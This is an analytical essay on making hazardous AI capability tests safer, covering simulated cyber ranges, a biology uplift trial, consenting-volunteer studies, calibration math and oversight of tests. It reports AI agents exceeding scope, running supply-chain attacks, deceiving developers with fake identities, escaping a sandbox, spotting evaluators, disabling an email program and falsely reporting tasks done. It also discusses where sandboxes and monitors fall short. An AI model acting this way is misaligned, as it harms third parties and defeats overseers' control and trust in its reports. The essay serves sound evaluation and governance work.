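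In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Rasmussen retells the AI incidents as virus leaks from rival laboratories that regulate themselves and boast about how dangerous their viruses are. She points out that virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. Her contrast with AI companies is largely fair, but she also writes that virologists do not take catastrophic risks, which their critics dispute.

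Her joke about boasting points to a real difference. Fouchier had strong reasons to make his experiments look safe. An AI company may also want its tests to look safe, so that it can continue them, but it may want its models to look dangerous, because that makes them sound powerful. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the company's bias simply by raising all its risk estimates.

People assessing AI tests can check risk estimates against what has happened. Fouchier calculated the risk of his experiments from planned precautions. The same method, applied to Anthropic's hacking tests, would have put the chance of an attack on a real company close to zero, because the plan was to run the tests offline. It would have missed the misunderstanding that left the machines online.

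## Which safer tests come closest to direct measurement?

An evaluator who fears a mistake like the one that put Anthropic's models online can make sure there is nothing real for an agent to reach. She can also keep some real conditions but give the agent a harmless goal, work only with people who have agreed to take part, or test a model too weak to do much damage. Each option misses something a direct test would show.

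### Simulating the outside world

A full simulation copies the computers, organisations and people that an agent would meet, and has no working connection to the real ones. After its own incident in July 2026, AISI used a simulation to study *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker corrupts software and so harms everyone who installs it. The agents were assigned a security test whose scope excluded this software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI ran without cyber filters, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

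The simulation captured deception as well as hacking skill. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, much as Mythos 5 had done to a real maintainer in July, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI could also change one condition and run the test again. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

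The simulated people are the weak point. In July the real maintainer refused the malicious code. Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated developers succeeded far more often, perhaps because Astra is better at deceiving people, or perhaps because the simulated developers were easier to fool. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were fake. Such signs are hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI put an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, into a sandbox. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

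The result also depends on which environment the designers choose to build. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, the opposite of AISI's finding. Both may be right, because OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of ordinary coding work inside the company, while AISI gave the models a hacking task without the filters. AISI drew on past incidents and recommends this method, but it says it is an urgent and open question how to search for failures that no earlier model has shown.

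A newer simulation, Zero Energy, tests whether a model can find its own way through a well-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the simulated network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and that AISI planted no route through it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so evaluators can afford to repeat the test many times.

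AISI kept the internet off throughout the simulation, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. This made the test easier than AISI intended, but nobody outside was at risk because the simulation was closed. A similar mistake had earlier let Anthropic's models into real companies' systems.

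Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, AI defender or real users, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The missing security team is the most serious omission for evaluating strategic capability, which consists largely of overcoming people who notice and respond.

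The remaining hazard is that the model under test, which has strong hacking skills and no filters, could escape. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. Its published benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. Running it before a large simulation is a sensible precaution, although a model that fails to break out in the test may still be able to.

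### Realism without reach

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young claim that the environments of current propensity tests "can in our view get much more realistic without getting significantly more dangerous". These tests rely on harmless goals, surroundings where harm is difficult, and weak incentives for harmful actions.

Events in summer 2026 cast doubt on those precautions. Anthropic's models broke into real companies while pursuing a harmless goal, and OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox meant to make harm difficult. OpenAI's tasks were also impossible, which created an incentive to cheat.

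But all of these failures depended on a route to real systems, and none happened because a test looked too realistic. AISI's supply-chain simulation was realistic enough to bring out deception over many steps, and it harmed nobody. The claim therefore holds only for closed worlds. An evaluator can make one much more realistic with little extra danger as long as it stays closed, but giving an agent real money, real customers or a real connection adds more danger.

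Even a closed test environment can become more dangerous as it becomes more convincing, because an agent that escapes from a perfect copy of the internet cannot tell that it has left. Anthropic's internal research model mistook the real internet for a replica.

### Growing a harmless virus

Biologists have come closer than anyone else to a realistic test with a harmless goal. AI companies worried that a chatbot could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus, but their evidence came mostly from question-and-answer tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the published tests of eight companies. They thought the most informative of the common benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions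 in their own specialities, and leading models had scored higher.

Ho and Berg concluded that these scores made the danger plausible but didn't show that it was real. A multiple-choice question can't test whether someone has the manual skill to carry out the answer or could get access to a laboratory.

Luca Righetti proposed a "gold standard" test that would cover both, and later became a senior author of a trial that carried out part of the idea. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran in the summer of 2025.

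| | Righetti's proposal | The trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Non-experts, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet | 153 novices, 77 with AI models and the internet, 76 with only the internet |
| Goal | Make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish | Complete laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus |
| Equipment | $50,000 each and a secure laboratory like one in a garage; participants buy what they need and get past sellers' identity checks | A fully equipped laboratory; participants choose materials from a list that includes irrelevant ones |
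| Time | Perhaps three months | Eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours |

Participants received a broad objective for each task, with no recipe or help from a teacher. They could try as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models for the internet group. The other group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

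Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had beaten experts on the questions, but they did not noticeably help novices finish the work. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI help found YouTube more useful than any single model.

However, the proxies were partly right. People with AI help got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

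So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should choose the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Hong's trial was large enough to meet that standard for a fivefold increase. Whether a doubling should worry us depends on how many people would make the attempt.

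Ho and Berg had pointed out that laboratory trials can overstate how much AI helps if they supply equipment that a criminal would struggle to get, and understate it if real attackers would work longer and with more determination than the participants. Hong's trial had both problems, since it provided the laboratory and ended after eight weeks. It also tested models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about models released a year later.

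The remaining hazard is small because the participants made a virus that is not known to cause disease. But they learned general laboratory skills, and Righetti suggested having an expert supervise and a trusted team working with the police handle especially dangerous steps separately.

A test of strategic capability can't use this design directly. Although a harmless virus is about as difficult to grow as a dangerous one, people will fight less hard over a harmless prize. An agent that takes over a chess club's committee has shown some skill at planning and persuasion, but most of the members may not have cared who ran the club. Righetti's proposal also included buying equipment from sellers who are meant to be suspicious. The trial left this out, but it would have been better evidence of strategic ability than the laboratory work was.

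### People who agree to take part

If a test needs opponents who care about the outcome, an evaluator can recruit willing people and limit what they can lose. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week live laboratory of this kind. Twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own e-mail accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated machine, where it could run commands and edit its own instructions.

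Shapira and colleagues encouraged the researchers to break the agents, and the researchers did so with impersonation, social pressure and hidden instructions. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe habits to one another. One agent had no tool for deleting an e-mail it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its e-mail program. Agents sometimes reported unfinished tasks as finished. They also resisted some of these attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an e-mail.

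This set-up included real people, who adapted and cooperated in ways no designer had scripted. It can't give reliable rates, because everybody tried different things and a single success was enough to show a weakness. It also measured how well people could manipulate agents, whereas strategic capability is about how well an agent can manipulate people. The agents rarely took the initiative and kept asking their owners for instructions, even when told to act alone. Faulty scheduling software may have held them back further.

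That passivity also helped keep the experiment safe. The agents had real e-mail accounts and few restrictions on their tools, so a more capable and persistent model in the same laboratory could have contacted people who had not agreed to take part.

Persuasion studies test how well AI systems influence people, which is the direction of influence that matters for strategy. In December 2025 *Science* published large-scale experiments by AISI on what makes conversational AI persuasive. An evaluator could learn more from such a study by asking participants to donate real money, because a donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer saying that an argument was convincing. The evaluator could also compare the system with professional fundraisers, since strategic capability depends on how good the competition is.

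Persuading someone to donate is only one part of strategy. A donor can decide in one conversation, but an ally has to keep cooperating after rivals have argued against it. An evaluator could test more of strategy by giving 200 volunteers $50 each, telling them they may keep whatever they don't hand over, and letting an agent try to collect the money over several weeks while the volunteers organise against it. No volunteer can lose more than the $50 the evaluator gave them, and the total at stake is $10,000.

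The $50 cap limits both the harm and the evidence. People don't hire a lawyer or call the police over $50, so the agent doesn't face the kind of opposition that would protect a bank or a town council. Volunteers also know they are in a study. The harm can go beyond lost money, since people may keep a false belief or a grudge after the study ends, and the agent may learn things about them that they would rather have kept private.

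### Testing weaker models first

Evaluators can run more realistic tests on models known to be weak. They can give a weak model real money and real contacts, record how far it gets, repeat the test with a slightly better model, and estimate what the strongest one would do. Testing models that the public already has adds little risk. According to AISI, recent open models, whose files anyone can download, perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A realistic test on an open model therefore shows roughly what leading models could have done a few months before.

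The estimate goes wrong if ability jumps from one model to the next. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Anyone who had tested only Sol would have had no successes to extrapolate from.

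Steady progress can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. For a plan of ten independent steps with no retries, the chance of success rises like this:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

Each model improves by the same amount on the individual steps. An evaluator who records only whether the whole plan succeeded would see almost no danger from the first two models and then a serious danger from the next. The success rate on each step would give her an earlier warning, which is one reason to track partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did.

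Tracking steps helps only if stronger models take the same steps. In Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. Projections from weaker models are based on the assumption that the next model will do the same things better, so they can't predict new behaviour.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a new model's benchmark scores to estimate how much it would help its users. Researchers would first use existing trials to learn how much a higher score on each benchmark adds to that help. They would run new human trials only as spot checks and for models whose estimate crosses a set threshold. This is much faster than an eight-week trial, but it stops working when scores reach a benchmark's ceiling. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that scores on two of the three biology benchmarks companies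 used most were already close to the ceiling.

Deciding which models are weak is also risky, because that judgement rests on earlier tests and can go out of date, as AISI's view of open internet access had by the time it tested Mythos 5.

### Calibrating a proxy against a real test

*Calibration* means measuring how well a proxy predicts the result of a real test. An evaluator runs both on the same systems in a low-stakes setting, then uses the comparison to correct the proxy's results in the dangerous setting, where she can't run the real test.

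Suppose several agents each run a simulated shop and a real one, and the real shops earn on average 40% of the simulated profit. An evaluator would then expect an agent that makes $10,000 in the simulation to make about $4,000 in reality. This estimate is less reliable when fewer agents have run both shops. If eight agents show a correlation of 0.8 between the two settings, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96.

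Biology offers a rough example with real data. Vaccaro and colleagues measure how much a model helps people by dividing their performance with AI by their performance without it, which gives an uplift ratio. They report that Anthropic found a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 when people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. In Hong's laboratory trial, which used leading models from the same period, the ratio was about 1.4 for a typical task. Dividing the laboratory ratio by the planning ratio gives a correction of 0.57, so a future model with a planning ratio of 5 would have a laboratory ratio of about 2.8.

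But the uncertainty in Hong's estimate alone widens that prediction to a range of 1.5 to 5.2. The lower figure means modest help, and the upper one exceeds the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect. The two trials also involved different people and different tasks, so it would be better to put the same participants through both. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a possible model for the on-screen trial, in which novices worked through benchmarks including the Virology Capabilities Test.

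By accident, AISI has both live and simulated results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model went out of bounds in 1 of 35 live runs and completed an attack in 6.3% of simulated ones. With only 35 live runs, the true live rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, so the results can't show whether the simulation was accurate. The conditions also differed, because OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents in the live test how they could and could not use the internet.

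Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more systematic procedure, in which experts would rate each task on 18 features, such as complexity, required knowledge and how reversible its effects are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar a proxy must be to predict results on the real task. The proposed standard is low. Their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, at which the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the real results. In their worked example, which uses numbers assumed for illustration, a biology proxy has an 88% chance of meeting the standard. With the same numbers, a proxy that had nothing in common with the real task would still have a 68% chance.

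In this example, the safe and dangerous tasks have similar ratings on 14 of the 18 features. They differ most in how easy the activity is to detect, how reversible it is, how far it could spread and how soon it takes effect. These differences make the proxy safe, but the single similarity score of 0.78 does not show them.

For strategy, the same four features also change how everybody behaves. People who would accept the loss of a vending machine would organise against the loss of a town's warehouse, so a correction from the shop could make the agent look more dangerous than it is. Other errors could make it look less dangerous. A model may do its best in a harmless business simulation but hold back when the test is obviously about seizing power, and a system much stronger than any in the calibration may find routes the others never tried. An old correction also stops applying if a developer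 trains its models on the proxy, because their scores will rise whether or not their real ability does.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend checking a propensity test on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. An evaluator could check a test of strategic capability in a similar way, by having people play the agent's role. If experienced negotiators score no better than beginners in a simulated town, the simulation isn't measuring negotiation skill.

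She can also raise the stakes in stages, for instance by running both tests with $300, then $3,000, then $30,000. If the correction shifts at each stage, she shouldn't rely on it for $3 million. If it stays the same, she has some reason to trust it at slightly higher stakes, but each stage she adds is a more hazardous direct test.

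## When is a hazardous test worth running, and who should decide?

An evaluator who has run every safer test may still not know whether a system is dangerous, and must then decide whether to run a riskier one. Economists judge such choices by the *value of information*, which is how much a test improves the outcome by changing a decision. If the developer would release the system regardless of the result, or hold it back regardless, the test has no such value and isn't worth any risk.

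Release is only one of the decisions a test can change. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations also help the company choose which safeguards to add to a model and what its next round of safety training should cover. The example below leaves out those choices, so the developer can only release the system or hold it back.

### An invented example

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system causes society a loss of 1,000 units, and releasing a harmless one causes none. Holding back any system causes a loss of 50, because people can't use it. Without a test, the expected loss is 100 (10% of 1,000) if the developer releases the system and 50 if the developer holds it back, so the developer should hold it back.

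Suppose a harmless proxy catches 80% of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 systems, ten are dangerous and the proxy catches eight. The developer holds back those eight, at a cost of 400, and releases the other 92, including two dangerous ones that together cost 2,000. The average cost is 24 per system, which is 26 less than if the developer held everything back.

A direct test might catch all ten. Holding them back would mean a loss of 500, or an average of 5 per system. But during the test, each dangerous system has a probability *q* of causing the full loss of 1,000. That adds 10% × *q* × 1,000 per system, so the expected loss per system with the direct test alone is 5 + 100*q*. This is lower than the expected loss with the proxy alone only if *q* is below 19%.

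The developer can also run the proxy on all 100 systems and the direct test only on the 92 that pass. It still holds back ten systems, at an average cost of 5. But the proxy removes eight of the ten dangerous systems, so only two go through the direct test. Since only dangerous systems can cause the loss, the hazard falls fivefold to 2% × *q* × 1,000, and the total is 5 + 20*q*.

Running the direct test after the proxy gives a lower expected loss than using the proxy alone whenever *q* is below 95%. The test therefore appears worth running even if a dangerous system would cause a disaster during it nine times out of ten. Without it, the developer would release every system that passed the proxy, and a dangerous system always causes the loss once released.

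The answer changes if holding a system back costs only 5, perhaps because an older model does almost the same job.

| What the developer does | Expected cost if holding back costs 50 | Expected cost if holding back costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases without testing | 100 | 100 |
| Holds back without testing | 50 | 5 |
| Runs the proxy alone | 24 | 5 |
| Runs the direct test alone | 5 + 100*q* | 0.5 + 100*q* |
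| Runs the proxy, then the direct test | 5 + 20*q* | 0.5 + 20*q* |

With the lower cost, the proxy has no value on its own. A system that passes it still has a 2-in-92 chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss from releasing it is about 22. The developer should therefore hold back every system, whatever the proxy shows. But the proxy is still useful as a filter, because with it the direct test is worth running whenever *q* is below 22.5%, instead of only below 4.5%.

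Suppose *q* is 50%. If holding back means a loss of 50, running both tests means a loss of 15, compared with 24 for the proxy alone. If holding back means a loss of 5, running both tests means a loss of 10.5, and the developer does better by not testing at all. The hazard is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know the loss from holding back before she can decide whether a test is worth running.

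### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody knows the probabilities. The 10% can't be estimated from past cases, because there is no record of AI systems seizing power, and the answer can depend heavily on it. If the chance of danger were 50% and the loss from holding back were 5, the direct test would be worth running after the proxy only if *q* were below 2.5%, instead of 22.5%. When little is lost by holding back, an evaluator who thinks a system is more likely to be dangerous needs a safer test.

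The probability *q* is also uncertain and differs between systems. The fivefold reduction assumes that the dangerous systems the proxy misses are no more likely to cause a disaster in the direct test than those it catches. But the proxy may miss a system because the system recognised the test and held back, or because it works in ways nobody foresaw. Such a system may be better at getting past containment. Suppose *q* is 5% for the eight systems the proxy catches and 50% for the two it misses. The hazard of the direct test alone is then 14, and running the proxy first reduces it only to 10.

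Developers can gather some evidence about *q* by testing their containment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet from its research systems. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have a model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A person should supervise closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access. These exercises can reveal a weak sandbox, but a model that fails to escape may not have found the way out yet.

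The example also assumes a perfect direct test, while a real one gives only a lower bound on what a system can do. Suppose the direct test misses half of the dangerous systems that get past the proxy. If holding back a system costs 50, running both tests now costs 14.5 + 20*q*, and the limit on *q* falls from 95% to 47.5%. If holding back costs 5, the direct test has no value even if it is perfectly safe. One in 91 of the systems that passed both tests would still be dangerous, so releasing a system that passed would carry an expected loss of about 11. That is more than the cost of holding it back, so the developer would hold back every system whatever the direct test showed. A month-long trial of strategic capability that ends before the system has much power could easily miss half of the dangerous systems.

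Adding up expected losses is harder to defend when a loss is irreversible. It makes a loss of 1,000 equal to 20 losses of 50, although a society can recover from each of the smaller losses. Waiting also leaves time for containment and proxies to improve. Suppose *q* is 50% today, a year's work on containment would cut it to 5%, and the delay would cause a loss of 5. If holding back causes a loss of 50, the total expected loss is 15 for testing now and 11 for testing in a year, including the delay. A developer that compares only testing now with not testing would miss the better option of waiting a year.

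The calculation also weighs one party's gain against another's loss. The company that runs the test gets the information, while a shopkeeper who never agreed to take part may lose her business. The company could set aside money to compensate her, but it can't compensate a whole society for losing control of its institutions.

A developer's own costs can lead it to a different decision from the one that is best for society. If a company holds back a model, it may lose 50 in sales, but its customers may lose only 5 by switching to a rival's model. At a *q* of 50%, the company would run the direct test after the proxy, even if it counted every outsider's loss in full, although society would be better off if it didn't.

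### Testing with limits, avoiding realism or holding back

Evaluators who favour realistic tests with strict limits argue that attackers will use every tool they can get, so a sealed test may understate what they could do with a model. After its own incident, AISI said it wanted to keep the realism its cyber tests need while building finer controls into them. Anthropic lets outside evaluators use internet access in some tests of unreleased models if it and the evaluator conclude that they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. They have to judge this before they know what the model can do, which is difficult.

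CSIS says safe tests should not reproduce real crises perfectly, and proposes measuring how much closer AI brings a particular person or group to causing harm. It compares the harm to a gate at the top of a ladder. People start with some of the rungs, such as money, expertise or an audience, and evaluators need to find out which of the missing ones AI supplies. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus. The later laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether novices completed the work, so the model had supplied one rung but others were still missing.

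An evaluator could apply the ladder to strategy by listing what an agent would need to take over a town's taxi trade, such as cash, drivers, licences and passengers' trust. She could test its planning and bargaining in simulation, and use volunteers to test whether it can win trust, without letting it run a taxi company. This works well for assessing a person who misuses AI, because she can find out what that person already has. It is less reliable for a system acting on its own, since a good strategist may acquire what it lacks or reach the goal without it. CSIS recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of their tests, and that government agencies buying AI systems require repeated evaluations and incident reports.

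People who want developers to hold back systems argue that if nobody can safely test for a danger, its possible presence is a reason not to build or release the system. Barnett and Thiergart come close to this view. They argue that evaluations should not be the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe, because a test that doesn't find a capability is not strong evidence that the system lacks it. They add that a powerful misaligned model could lead to loss of control during training or internal use, before anyone considers releasing it.

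OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings surprises. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards.

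Holding back does not remove the danger if a rival builds the same system. Taken to its conclusion, the argument for holding back would also stop work on every sufficiently capable model, because nobody can prove that such a model lacks a dangerous ability. Some of its supporters would accept that. In the invented example, holding back is the best choice only when waiting does little harm and the test is hazardous. Both conditions probably hold for an open-ended test of a strong, unreleased system. They are less likely to hold for a narrow test, such as whether a model can persuade volunteers to give up money they were given for the experiment.

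### New practices after the summer of 2026

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after making changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Agents used to have internet access by default in cyber tests, but staff must now justify it. New monitoring can block actions during a test, and AISI designs its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

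Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with conditions for every partner organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards. By default, the tests must run without internet access. Before each evaluation, the partner must check that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. It must write the boundaries into every prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false, as it was in Anthropic's own tests. The partner must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

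Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy in the spring. It says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that by November the company had temporarily stopped many of its tests with internet access.

OpenAI paused some work that let models run code or use the internet, and temporarily slowed its testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also began rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November it was training its frontier models without live internet access, and it required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release.

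These changes address the summer's failures well, though some depend on the model following its instructions or on a monitor recognising what it is doing. In an NCSC statement in August, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. Live monitoring addresses that concern for a hacking agent, whose forbidden actions are often recognisable as they happen. It would be less effective in a test of strategy, where each step in a harmful plan may look like ordinary business.

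### Who approves a test

The organisation that runs a hazardous test usually also decides whether to run it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

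METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two company commitments that can conflict. Companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during evaluations, and to halting development if a worrying capability appears before the right safeguards are in place. But a company may have to draw out a capability to learn that it has appeared, and drawing it out may be the hazardous step. A company could reduce the conflict by requiring the safeguards for the next level of capability before running a test that might reveal that level.

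Outsiders now see more of this work. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals limit its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well but argues that the terms fall short of a September pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

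The assessors can investigate how OpenAI manages its risks and tell the public what they find, which may make the company more careful, but OpenAI still decides whether a test goes ahead. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing remains inside the companies that build the models.

### What governments require

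The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them adversarially (by deliberately trying to make them misbehave) and keep them secure. The Act's Code of Practice asks for thorough elicitation. Both push developers towards more demanding tests, but neither requires an outside body to approve each test beforehand.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet its obligations under the Act and under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI says the framework covers risks that include harmful manipulation and loss of control, the two closest to strategic capability. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the break-in at Hugging Face. A ruling against OpenAI could make developers more careful,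 but a court would act only after the harm.

The EU Act does require advance approval for some real-world tests of what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company testing one on real people before selling it generally has to submit a plan to a national authority and get the participants' informed consent. These rules depend on the system's intended use, so they don't automatically cover a general-purpose model being tested for strategic capability. But they show that a regulator can review a real-world test of AI before it begins.

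The most specific government guidance on safe testing is *Securing AI testing environments*, which appeared on the Australian Signals Directorate's website on 12 November 2026. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI hacking ability, especially tests that reduce a model's safeguards or give it access to tools and networks. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to limit that access and make it easy to withdraw, and to practise an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. The guidance is not binding, and it covers only cybersecurity, not agents that spend money or recruit allies.

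The UK is working towards standards more slowly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes, with members on five continents, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July. The guidance was published two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and five days before AISI discovered its own incident, too early to reflect lessons from either.

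### What biology's review system offers

The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research has an independent panel decide on borderline proposals, rather than the scientists who want to do the experiments. The government can enforce this because it pays for much of the research. It can't use funding to enforce such decisions on AI companies that pay for their own tests, so a similar panel for AI would need either a law or the companies' agreement.

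Developers have similar leverage over outside evaluators because they control access to unreleased models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now requires its testing partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. But nobody has the same leverage over Anthropic's own tests.

A panel that reviewed every AI test would also have far too much to do, since companies run evaluations many thousands of times. Anthropic's training environments show how review can fail at this scale. By the spring of 2026 the company was creating them faster than it could check them, and it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in use too long.

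Reviewers could instead approve types of test and set limits for each. A developer could run closed simulations under general rules, and would need separate approval only to give a system live internet access, real money or contact with people who had not agreed to take part. The panel would then review few proposals. A review lasting several weeks would be a heavy burden on a routine hacking test that takes an afternoon, though it would add little delay to an open-ended test that takes months.

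The reviewers should be independent of whoever runs the test, even when that is a government institute. AISI has no model to sell, but it still failed to reconsider its policy on internet access in time. Independence will be hard to arrange because few people have the necessary expertise. METR and Apollo, for example, both test models and assess the companies that build them. CSIS wants the US Congress to fund secure cyber ranges, controlled biological facilities and lasting expertise inside government. This would widen the choice of reviewers and give them somewhere safer to send a hazardous test.

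A panel might refuse too often, because the public would blame it for a disaster in a test it had approved but would rarely notice the harm from a danger that a rejected test would have revealed. One remedy is to make the panel answer the same questions for each proposal and publish as much of its reasoning as security allows. It should say which decision the result could change, what harm waiting would do and to whom, and whether the developer has already run the best available proxy. It should also estimate the chance that containment fails, so that outsiders can dispute the figure, as Fouchier's critics disputed his.
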